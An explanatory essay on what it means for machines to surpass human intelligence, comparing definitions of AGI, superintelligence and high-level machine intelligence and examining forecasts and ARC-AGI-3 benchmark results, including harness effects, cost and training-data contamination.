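# What it means to say machines will surpass human intelligence: particular tasks or intelligence overall

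## Two meanings of "machines will surpass human intelligence"

The statement that machines will surpass human intelligence has two common meanings. It can mean that machines will do one or more specified tasks better than people do (*task-level superiority*), or that they will exceed people across virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new ones (*general superiority*). A machine with general superiority is also better than people at most particular tasks, but task-level superiority does not imply general superiority. Some of the confusion in public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) comes from assuming that it does.

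Chess illustrates the difference. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and chess programs now play better than any human. But people don't generally consider a chess program more intelligent than a person, since a program like Deep Blue can't do things as ordinary as reading a newspaper.

Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, in *The limits of machine intelligence*, attribute this judgement to breadth. A person is more intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because people can apply the same mental resources to a vastly wider set of tasks, not because they are faster or better at arithmetic. AlphaGo learned Go by playing millions of games against itself and could not apply any of that skill to anything else. The researchers also credit bees and crows with intelligence by this standard, because these animals reach their goals in changing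 surroundings. The paper's verdicts on the AI of 2019, the year it dates from, are out of date, but the reason for ranking a person above a game-playing program does not depend on them.

Emphasizing breadth may just be a way to deny machines credit. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, writing well before the current models, reported the suggestion that a capability stops counting as intelligent once AI researchers work out how to produce it. Chess was considered the height of intelligence until Deep Blue won. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives a more recent example in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio, an expert on AI and cognitive science at MIT, called describing the content of an image one of the most intellectually challenging things a machine could do and said it was at least two decades away. The following month, Google showed a system that could do it. When a journalist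 asked Poggio about this, he questioned whether the ability was true intelligence.

The complaint has some force. Shevlin and colleagues answer that we learned from the programs that playing chess or Go does not require general intelligence. People may have taken chess as a sign of wider ability because a strong human player has usually learned a great deal else as well. A standard of breadth can also be stated before anybody knows which tasks machines will master next, so people who state it in advance have no excuse for changing it later.

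### Narrow AI and artificial general intelligence

*Narrow AI* does well at specific tasks but cannot apply its abilities outside them. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are the usual examples. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI vary a lot, so two people who disagree about whether it has arrived may only be using different definitions. Shevlin and colleagues, for example, require a system that can solve almost all the tasks humans can, which is stricter than "most".

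Some systems do not fit neatly under either label. By 2024 Kurzweil was describing language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini as spreading into many domains, from writing essays to passing bar exams. Such systems are plainly not narrow in the way a chess program is, but range alone does not put them at human level in most of what they attempt. A machine can have a *jagged profile*, meaning that it is far above people at one task and well below them at another.

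AGI as defined here means matching people, so someone could expect AGI and still doubt that machines will surpass anybody. Kurzweil thinks there would be hardly any gap between matching people and surpassing them. He argues from the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Judges would easily identify a machine that solved any mathematics problem instantly, so a program must appear less able than it is to pass. He infers that by the time machines match people in the machines' weakest abilities, they will be far beyond the best humans in most fields. This is a reasonable guess about machines whose abilities are uneven, but it assumes that their weakest abilities will eventually reach human level, which someone sceptical of AGI doubts.

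### Superintelligence

The idea of a machine that surpasses humans in everything is older than most of the programs mentioned so far. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a very high standard because it covers every intellectual activity and compares the machine with the best human in each. The machine would have to outplay the strongest chess player and also out-argue the finest philosopher.

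Good distinguished chess programs from the ultraintelligent machine he was defining. He valued chess programs because they shed light on artificial intelligence and were not too difficult to write. But he thought even a win over a grandmaster might be "a hollow victory" if the program had merely stored an opening trap. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the first rank before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions and makes memorised openings much less useful. He expected much more of an ultraintelligent machine, which would learn from experience, rather as a child does, and would need great facility in ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

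The word now in general use is *superintelligence*, and its best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book of that name, quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), he tentatively applied the word to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" is a little weaker than Good's "all", since a machine that was very poor at some minor skill could still qualify. Bostrom also compares the machine with humans, whereas Good compared it with the cleverest humans. But both definitions require general superiority, so no chess program comes close to satisfying either.

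Yorick Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom, quotes another version of his definition, in which machines surpass the best current human minds in "many very general cognitive domains". This appears to be a weaker requirement than surpassing them in virtually all domains. Wilks explains that the definition must include breadth because computers have long outperformed us in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess, and without the clause about domains a pocket calculator might count.

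An earlier version of the definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), is clearer than the later one about what counts as an intellect. It requires an intellect that far outdoes even the best human brains in nearly every field, and it counts social skills and wisdom among these fields as well as creative work in science. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at many things. For instance, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A set of networked computers could qualify, however. So the parts must make up one intellect that is itself better in nearly every field. A large collection of specialised programs, one for each task, would presumably fail this test even if no task remained at which people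 could beat all of them.

Bostrom also leaves open how a superintelligence would work and whether it would have conscious experience. In 1998 he allowed that it might consist of cultured brain tissue, and in 2014 he set aside the question of experience as one that matters for other purposes, some of them moral. Because his definition concerns performance, a person who is certain that no machine will ever feel anything can consistently accept that superintelligence is coming.

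Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which Erler and Müller describe as systems that vastly surpass humans in particular domains and have no use outside them. Their examples are Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a Google program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. In this usage, superintelligence has existed since the 1990s, and a headline about "superintelligent AI" could be true of a chess program. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone which meaning is intended.

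Domains also differ enormously in size. Erler and Müller discuss a proposed adviser that would reason about moral questions better than any human expert. They accept that such a system need not be an AGI, but they doubt that advice on money, careers or health requires more complex reasoning than sound moral advice does. If they are right, whoever could build the moral adviser could probably build the others too. A machine that surpassed humans in so broad a domain would already be some way towards surpassing them in general, which is hardly true of a machine that surpassed them at chess. A claim about "a domain" is therefore difficult to assess without knowing how much the domain covers.

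Writers who expect superintelligence often expect it to come from *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs a better version of itself, which then designs an even better one. Good's prediction of an "intelligence explosion" rests on this process, since his machine would by definition surpass us at intellectual activities, including designing machines.

### Uploaded minds and superior machines

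A *whole brain emulation* is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. To make one, engineers would have to record the brain's structure very finely, turn the record into a working model and run it. *Mind uploading* means moving a person's mind to a computer, usually by this method. People use the two terms interchangeably, but uploading also implies that the person survives the move. An emulation might talk and decide just as the original person would have done, and people could still disagree about whether that person had survived or the computer only held a good copy.

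One link between uploading and machine intelligence is the brain, which people have long regarded as a design to imitate. Good estimated that $100 billion might be enough to simulate all the neurons of a brain, at $10 for each artificial neuron, but he doubted that anyone would spend more than about £100 million. Bostrom's 1998 paper estimates the computing power needed in more detail. It assumes that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (the connections between neurons), and that each synapse carries around 100 signals a second at about five bits a signal. That comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated only 10¹⁴, based on the retina. Using the higher figure, Bostrom expected supercomputers to be fast enough to simulate a brain neuron by neuron by about 2015 if computing power doubled every twelve months, or by about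 2024 if it doubled every eighteen.

Good and Bostrom were asking how to build an intelligent machine, not how to upload a person, so any working brain would do. Bostrom even expected engineers to simplify the neurons heavily and to replace blocks of a thousand of them with something that needed less computation. This is sensible if the aim is intelligence, but someone who hoped to wake up inside the computer would want to know what the simplification had left out.

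Ray Kurzweil's forecasts also combine the two subjects, and he has probably done more than anyone to put them before the public together. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted supercomputers powerful enough to emulate human intelligence by 2010, good software models of it by the mid-2020s, and machines that pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. After that, the machines would improve their own designs in a cycle too fast for unaided humans to follow. The software was to come from reverse-engineering the brain, helped by scanners whose resolution he said was doubling every year. He discussed "Uploading the Human Brain" at the end of the same chapter. A reader convinced by his account of brain research would naturally believe in both.

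His 2024 book keeps 2029 as the date for the Turing test and puts the Singularity, his name for the transformation that follows, at around 2045. He expects that by then people will have merged with AI by connecting their brains to extra layers of "virtual neurons" in the cloud. This is a third idea, distinct from superior machines and from uploading, because the original brain stays in place and keeps working. The difference is easy to miss, especially because the publisher's description of the book also mentions minds that "can be stored and duplicated".

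Readers often accept or reject the whole set of forecasts together. Others accept the forecast about machines but reject the one about uploading, and may feel they need to explain why. On the face of it, the first is about how well machines will perform, while the second is about whether engineers can copy a particular brain and what would happen to the person whose brain it was. Whether someone can accept the first and doubt the second depends on which meaning of "surpass" they have in mind and what exactly they doubt about uploading.

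### Questions to settle

The questions are easiest to take in this order, because the later answers lean on the earlier ones.

1. What does the particular claim mean? A reader needs to know which tasks it covers, which people the machines are to beat (ordinary adults, experts, the best individual or a large organisation), and whether one machine is to do it all or many machines between them.
2. If the claim is about a task or a job, do machines really beat people at it, and under what conditions?
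3. If it is about intelligence overall, by what rule do results on many separate tasks add up to one verdict?
4. If it comes with a date, what definition did the forecasters have in front of them when they gave it?
5. What follows about superintelligence, if anything does?
6. What does a sceptic about mind uploading deny: that anyone could build the emulation, that it would have experiences, or that the person would survive?
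7. Given those answers, can someone expect superior machines and doubt uploading without contradiction?

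## Working out what a particular claim says

Nobody can test the claim that machines will soon translate better than people without knowing which texts, which people and how soon the speaker means. To make it testable, a reader has to settle five things: the tasks, the people in the comparison, whether a single machine has to do everything, the conditions under which machines and people compete, and the date. Speakers often settle only one or two of these, but the reader can ask about the rest or work out what would follow from each likely answer.

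### The tasks

"Translation" includes both menus and court judgments, and a machine may be excellent at one and poor at the other. The reader therefore needs a list of the tasks a claim covers, or at least a rule for deciding which tasks it covers.

Some claims specify clearly what a machine must do. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do each of 39 tasks. One task was to beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. This specifies the games, the opponents, the practice allowed and the share of games the machine must win. Another was to prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today". The word "today" fixes the standard, which journals may well raise once machines can prove theorems.

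"Every task" is the other extreme. The same survey defined *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers told respondents to ignore any aspect of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. Without this exception the claim could never come true, since a court that admits only human jurors would reject any machine, however capable. "Every task" also includes physical work, such as wiring a new house, which was one of the 39 tasks. Someone who means only desk work therefore needs to say so.

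### The reference human

A claim that machines will surpass "humans" could refer to the median adult, the well-educated adult, the domain expert or the whole human population. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, points out that these all set different thresholds. For example, most adults cannot translate German at all, so a machine that beats the median adult at translating German has achieved much less than one that beats professional translators.

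The *reference human* (the person or group machines are compared with) can also change from task to task. No single person is the best surgeon, the best novelist and the best mathematician, so a claim that machines will match the best expert in every field compares them with thousands of specialists, each in their own subject. A machine could fall slightly short of every one of these specialists and still have a wider range of expertise than any human has ever had.

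### One machine or many

"For every lock there is a key that opens it" and "There is a key that opens every lock" use nearly the same words, but the order of "every" and "there is" changes what they mean. The first is true of an ordinary street, while the second would mean that a single key opens everyone's door.

Claims about machines have the same ambiguity. On the *many-machines reading*, for every task there is some machine that beats humans at it. On the *single-system reading*, there is one machine that beats humans at every task. Logicians write "for every" as ∀ and "there is at least one" as ∃. If B(m, t) means that machine m beats the reference human at task t, the two readings are:

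- Many machines: ∀t ∃m B(m, t)
- Single system: ∃m ∀t B(m, t)

The many-machines reading allows a different machine for each task, whereas the single-system reading requires the same machine for every task. The single-system reading implies the many-machines reading, because the one machine can serve for each task, but the reverse does not hold. If chess and Go were the only tasks, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo the only machines, each game would have a machine that beats people, but no machine would play both. Adding AlphaZero, which plays both at superhuman strength, would make the single-system reading true for these two tasks.

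The definition of HLMI uses the plural "machines". A separate machine for each task would satisfy it, so anyone who predicts HLMI is committed only to the many-machines reading. Some respondents may have pictured a single machine that did everything, but the wording doesn't require one. This is easier to see in the survey's other definition, *full automation of labor* (FAOL), which holds when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" better and at lower cost than people. The machines can differ from one occupation to the next, several might share one occupation, and nobody needs to have built them yet.

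An engineer could try to remove the difference by putting all the specialised programs behind a front end that passes each request to the right one, and calling the bundle one machine. This works for a fixed list of separate tasks if the front end sorts requests reliably. It works much less well for tasks that nobody foresaw, which may have no matching program, or for tasks that need several skills at once. Bostrom would also ask whether the bundle amounted to one intellect. So a person who claims that "a machine" will do everything should say what counts as one machine.

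### The conditions

Whether a machine beats a translator may depend on how long each has, what each may look up, and who pays for the computing. HLMI includes two such conditions, that the machines be "unaided" and that they work more cheaply than people. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a fuller set for the kind of AI he describes in *The Adolescence of Technology*. It would have no body, but it would have everything a remote worker has, including a keyboard, a mouse, video and the internet. It would work on its own for hours, days or weeks, and ask for clarification when needed. Amodei compares its skill with that of the most capable people in the world, so the reference human is clear too.

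A claim that machines will surpass people at a task should include how often the machine has to succeed and how bad its failures may be. A machine might translate 95 contracts out of 100 better than a human translator but leave out the word "not" in the other five. A law firm would be foolish to use its translations unchecked.

The word "can" needs attention as well. It may mean that a machine does the task now, that somebody could build one that did, or that employers have put one to work. For their separate tasks, Grace and colleagues called something feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. For HLMI they told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". The difference between the two can be large. According to NDTV, two economists at Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, estimated that language models could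 in theory assist with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematics occupations, while actual use covered 33%. (Assisting with a task is also a good deal less than doing it better than a person.)

### The date

A date is not much use without a probability. "By 2030" might mean that the speaker is nearly certain, that 2030 is the speaker's best guess, or just that it could happen by then. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises this problem about a forecast from Anthropic. It notes that phrases such as "we expect" sound like a probability above 50%, and asks what figure the company has in mind. It also matters who will judge the prediction, because if a company keeps its most powerful models to itself for a while, outsiders may not know whether its prediction came true on time.

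The same post includes a forecast that is easier to check because it gives a date, a kind of work, a reference human and a success rate. The writer expects that by early 2027, AI systems will succeed more often than not, without help, at tasks that would take a full working day for a skilled research engineer at the company who has little background on the particular task.

The claim about translation can now be made specific enough to bet on, for example: there is a 70% chance that, by the end of 2028, a single system on public sale will translate German commercial contracts into English better than translators with five years' experience, at lower cost and with no human correction. To test this, independent lawyers would compare 200 pairs of translations without knowing which came from the machine, and would count any reversal of meaning as a failure.

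### Levels of AGI and DeepMind's definitions

How good a machine is and how broad it is can vary separately. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, arranges AI systems on a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. AlphaGo, for example, has very high performance and very little generality. The grid has five levels of AGI. According to Aguilera Briones, the researchers put the leading language models of the time on the lowest, "Emerging AGI". They judged that no public system had yet reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI. At the top level, a machine outperforms individual experts at virtually everything.

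A system that does well on some tasks and poorly on others is hard to place on the grid, because someone has to decide how to combine those results before giving it a level.

A more recent report from the same laboratory, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines its terms partly by reference to this grid. It uses "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as a single person, meaning one with median human performance on most cognitive tasks. This is Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI". The researchers expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already exceed people in many respects. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), a much higher level, has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Systems that are superhuman in a single domain, such as AlphaGo, do not qualify.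 These are informal descriptions of regions on a continuous scale, which the researchers ground in a theoretical measure of average performance over all computable tasks.

Comparing machines with humans is awkward because humans keep getting better tools. A chemist with a modern AI assistant can do things the same chemist could not have done in 2010. If the tools count towards the human score, every advance in AI also raises the standard that AI has to meet. Genewein and colleagues take this to its extreme, where people could reach any level on any task by building a superintelligence and asking it to do the work. If that counts as human performance, no machine could ever surpass humans.

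They solve this by comparing the ASI with people limited to the tools of a fixed date. As a rough guide, an ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and learning available in 2010. Such a group would put in hundreds of thousands of person-years, about what an entire specialised research field or a large corporation could supply. The ASI should also finish in a tenth of the time or less.

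They considered another definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected it partly because it might be much harder to meet, and partly because it encourages people to overlook that humans would still be needed to put the system to uses that humans find worthwhile, even if they could add no useful thinking.

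Fixing the tools at 2010 stops the standard from moving, but nobody can observe the standard directly, since nobody is going to assemble 20,000 experts, take away everything invented since 2010 and wait ten years. Judges would have to estimate how far such a group would have got, and their estimates might differ considerably. Bostrom refused to count the scientific community as a superintelligence, whereas Genewein and colleagues make an organisation of roughly that kind the standard an ASI must outperform. They also allow one ASI to consist of millions of instances running in parallel, so what they count as a single system could closely resemble a large group.

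### Tao Lin's forecast

Tao Lin works on safeguards at Anthropic, including blocking requests to the company's Claude models for help with weapons or hacking. In a November 2026 interview with Palisade Research, he forecast "broadly superhuman AI" by about the end of 2027. Palisade is a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI and opposes building superhuman intelligence for now. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become* dates the interview to 15 November and notes that the forecast was Lin's own, not Anthropic's.

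Indulgexpress' *Will humans become permanently unemployable?* quotes Lin's definition: AI "as good as or better than the best expert at almost every field". His examples included programming, filmmaking and politics. This is a very demanding standard, but AI only has to match the best expert to meet it. The business site People Matters began its report by saying that AI could "surpass" human expertise, which is a stronger claim than the definition supports.

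Other parts are less clear. "Almost every field" doesn't specify which fields he would exempt. Politics is a hard case, because voters and other politicians may insist on dealing with a human being, and Lin's definition has no exception like the one for jurors in HLMI. It is also hard to tell whether he means one machine or many, because "AI" without an article, like "software", can refer to one program or to all of them.

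People Matters quotes him as putting the date "something like 1.3 years" away and then at "end of 2027". Since 1.3 years from publication would be about March 2028, he evidently did not intend much precision. The published accounts also give no probability for the date. If no such AI existed on 1 January 2028, it would be hard to say how wrong he had been.

Most of the headlines were about a different claim, Lin's prediction that almost everyone would become permanently unemployable. That prediction is about adoption, and Lin kept it separate from his forecast about capability. He expects a long delay between AI being able to replace people and actually replacing them, because there are not enough robots. Asked whether the job losses would happen within 15 months, he said no, according to Infobae's *Un investigador de Anthropic advierte que casi todos los humanos van a* (2026). Lin also gave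 a chance of perhaps 20% that AI would end up removing humanity "from the equation". People shared this as a forecast of extinction, but the same article points out that in the same answer he said he did not think outright extinction was so likely.

### Five claims compared

The table applies the same questions to Lin's forecast and to four definitions. The last column is empty for the four definitions because a definition is not a prediction until someone attaches a date to it.

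| Claim | Tasks | Reference human | One machine or many | Conditions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine (1965) | All intellectual activities | Any person, however clever | One | None stated | None |
| Bostrom's superintelligence (2014) | Virtually all domains of interest | "Humans"; the best human brains in his 1998 version | One intellect, possibly a network of computers | None stated | None |
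| HLMI, from Grace and colleagues | Every task, leaving aside any advantage of simply being human | Human workers | Many will do | Unaided, cheaper than people, feasible but not necessarily in use | None; respondents supplied their own |
| ASI, from Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 tools | One system, possibly of millions of instances | Reliable, and about ten times faster or more | None |
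| Lin's "broadly superhuman AI" (2026) | Almost every field | The best expert in each field | Unclear | Capability only, not adoption | About the end of 2027 |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. HLMI could arrive without a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which has to be one intellect. A machine could beat every individual at every intellectual activity, as Good required, and still not be an ASI because it lost to 20,000 well-organised experts. Lin's forecast could also come true without ASI, if AI only tied with the best experts. Genewein and colleagues place a system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, between AGI and ASI. AI that tied with the best experts would be a little better than that, but still well short of beating whole research fields. So "superhuman" in Lin's sense requires less than "superintelligence" does in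 DeepMind's, though a reader would not guess this from the words.

### Does "human level" mean anything?

Some critics think comparisons of this kind fail however carefully they are stated. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. There is also no standard set of tasks on which to compare them with machines, no agreed way of combining their abilities and no fixed limits on time or equipment. He adds that humans are not general in any formal sense, since they have adapted to a narrow range of circumstances and fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a computer.

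Majumdar thinks that claims about AGI are undefined, rather than false, unless the speaker supplies four things: a family of tasks, a distribution that gives how likely each task is to come up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, memory, practice and time. For a system A, he therefore writes AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B), with one symbol for each of the four, instead of AGI(A).

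This is a good objection to loose claims, but it also gives a way to repair them. Majumdar's four items overlap heavily with the choices described above, and his second is a useful addition. A machine might beat translators on a sample of mostly simple contracts and lose on a sample of mostly difficult ones, so the mix of cases matters as well as the list of tasks. Variation among humans matters less than the objection suggests, because it makes a difference only when the machine's performance falls within the human range. Chess programs beat the world champion, so nobody needs to decide which humans to compare them with. Someone can also claim that machines will surpass humans at a list of tasks without believing that humans are general.

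Another of Majumdar's arguments is harder to answer. He holds that a system can meet a definition of AGI on one distribution of tasks and fail it after an arbitrarily small change to that distribution. This matters more for some kinds of change than others. If a tester replaces one task in a hundred, an average score on a scale from 0 to 1 can fall by at most 0.01, so only a system that was barely passing could fail. But if the tester rewords every question slightly, the system might fail many of them. Testers should therefore reword the questions a system has passed and test it again before anyone extends the result to the whole subject.

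### Who chooses the tasks?

Aguilera Briones worries instead that the person making the claim usually chooses the tasks too. A company that wants to announce AGI can pick tests its model does well on. The results may be accurate, but the model would appear general because of the company's choice of tests.

To show how much depends on the definition, he tested a deliberately strong claim, that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked it against five families of definitions and a sixth position that refuses to give a yes-or-no verdict. Only definitions based on performance at chosen tasks supported the claim. The family that includes Morris and colleagues' levels did not, nor did those based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. For definitions based on replacing workers, the evidence was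 insufficient. He relied on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for newer models, and he acknowledges that doing all the scoring himself is a limitation. But he assessed the same systems throughout, so at least part of the disagreement must have come from the definitions.

He also suggests fixing the range of subjects before anyone sees the results and declaring any later change. He wants readers to ask separately who wrote the standard, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and whether outsiders can check it. He adds that an interested party may still be right, since a company could write a broad and rigorous test and an independent body could write a poor one. Sceptics are open to the same suspicion, because they can just as easily collect only the tasks that machines fail.

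The wording of a claim also affects how much of this kind of selection is possible. Someone who says that machines beat people at "many" tasks can choose the examples, while an opponent can refute a claim about "every" task by finding one exception. Bostrom, Lin, and Genewein and colleagues all use some form of "virtually all" or "almost every", which fall in between. These wordings are more plausible than "every", but they let the speaker dismiss a failure as a permitted exception, unless the speaker has said in advance how many exceptions there may be and how important.

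## Checking a claim that machines beat humans at a task or a job

Claims that a machine beat a human are easiest to check when they are about game matches. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½ over six games, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. The human opponent was known, both sides followed the same rules, and anyone who understood the game could see who had won. Neither machine won every game, so "beat" here means that the machine won more games than it lost.

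Most claims about current AI rest on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Even accurate results may not support a headline that machines beat humans. That also depends on who the humans were, what other software the machine used, what the run cost, whether the questions were in the machine's training data, and whether it would succeed again.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, raises nearly all of these problems. The best score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to either 62.7% or 99.9% by September, depending on which of two results you read.

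### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test therefore tries to measure learning rather than knowledge. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action (five keys, an undo and a click). The player isn't told the rules or the aim, and has to work them out by trying things and watching what changes, then win several levels that get harder. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so general knowledge is of little use. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition.

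The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each level, the testers divide the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the machine took, then square the result. A machine that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets (10/100)² = 1% for the level. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more.

At release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best machine score, 0.50%. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 called the contrast between humans at 100% and machines below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen the measure to get the result. One complaint was that the scoring very heavily penalizes anything slower than the human baseline.

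Squaring lowers the scores, but it can't explain a result of 0.5%. The testers stopped a model once it had used five times as many actions as a human on a level, so a level completed at the slowest permitted pace still earned about (1/5)² = 4%. A model that finished every game would have scored at least about 4% overall, so the models of March 2026 were failing to finish the games, not just finishing them slowly.

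### Who the humans were

momom2 has a better case about the human score. ARC Prize invited nearly 500 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, paid them, and gave them 90 minutes to play unfamiliar games with no instructions. About ten people tried each game. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level, and the designers revised or dropped the rest.

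"Humans solve 100%" therefore means that for every game there was somebody who could finish it. This is the many-machines reading applied to people. The selection of games guarantees the 100%, which is not any one person's score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. They add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

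The human baseline for the number of actions also leaves out people who didn't complete the level. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level and later switched to the median player among those who completed it. A machine that matches this median does as well as a typical player who completed the level, which is better than a typical player overall.

### The software around the model

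A language model takes in text or images and produces text. To play a game, it needs another program, called a *harness*, that shows it each new frame, passes its moves to the game and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

A harness can contain a lot of human intelligence. In one experiment in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, researchers built harnesses using three public games and then tested them on the other public games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The model could evidently see the first game well enough and send valid moves, but it needed a strategy that people had worked out, and that strategy didn't help with the second game. For this reason, the official tests at release gave models only a short, general instruction and no tools.

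Some harness features contain no advice about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described two. One retains the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, compaction, condenses a long history to fit within what the model can read at once. OpenAI had an interest in higher scores, but features like these could help with any long task.

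In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness adds memory features designed by the model's developer. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning allowed. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness.

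Each figure supports a different claim:

| Result | Conditions | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, humans | About ten people per game, at least two of whom finished it | Every game is within reach of some untrained people |
| 0.50%, Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | General instruction, no tools | The best models at release could not learn these games unaided |
| 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Standard harness | Astra is far better than earlier models under the same conditions |
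| 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Provider Adapter harness | With its own memory features, Astra learns these games about as efficiently as successful human players, or more so |

Comparing figures across these conditions leads to mistakes. Many news reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

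For a comparison with people, though, the higher figure seems fairer, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago without having to write it down. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions even after machines could finish the games.

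This is good evidence that Astra is better than ordinary members of the public at learning small, unfamiliar puzzle games. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra, its November model, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. This compares two machines, so it doesn't show whether either of them beats a professional. The scores also covered different numbers of tasks, 122 for Astra and 113 for Fable, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model stepped in. The missing tasks probably don't matter much, since Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on them than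 on the other 113 to close the gap.

### What the run cost

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. If people finish 42% of the games they try, as they did with the public ones, each finished game costs about $35. Astra was better than people at the games but cost roughly ten times as much. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper as well as better, so this result would not count towards it.

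These prices may not last long. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI charges 20% less per unit of text for GPT-6.2 Astra than it did for GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model also uses less text for some kinds of work.

Differences in computing power can also make progress look faster than it was. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) objects to comparing OpenAI's result on the first ARC-AGI test with earlier scores, because the earlier programs ran on far less computing power. Competitors had already found that programs scored higher when given more computation to search through possible solutions.

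### Leaked questions

If a machine has seen the questions in training, it may only be recalling the answers. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The first two ARC-AGI tests presented puzzles to the model as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. In its reasoning on one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although nobody had told it which numbers stood for which colours, or even which test it was taking. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the training data must have included plenty of ARC-AGI material.

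This can happen without anyone stealing the private puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, perhaps millions of times. If the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, this is nearly as good as training on the private puzzles themselves. ARC Prize therefore deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

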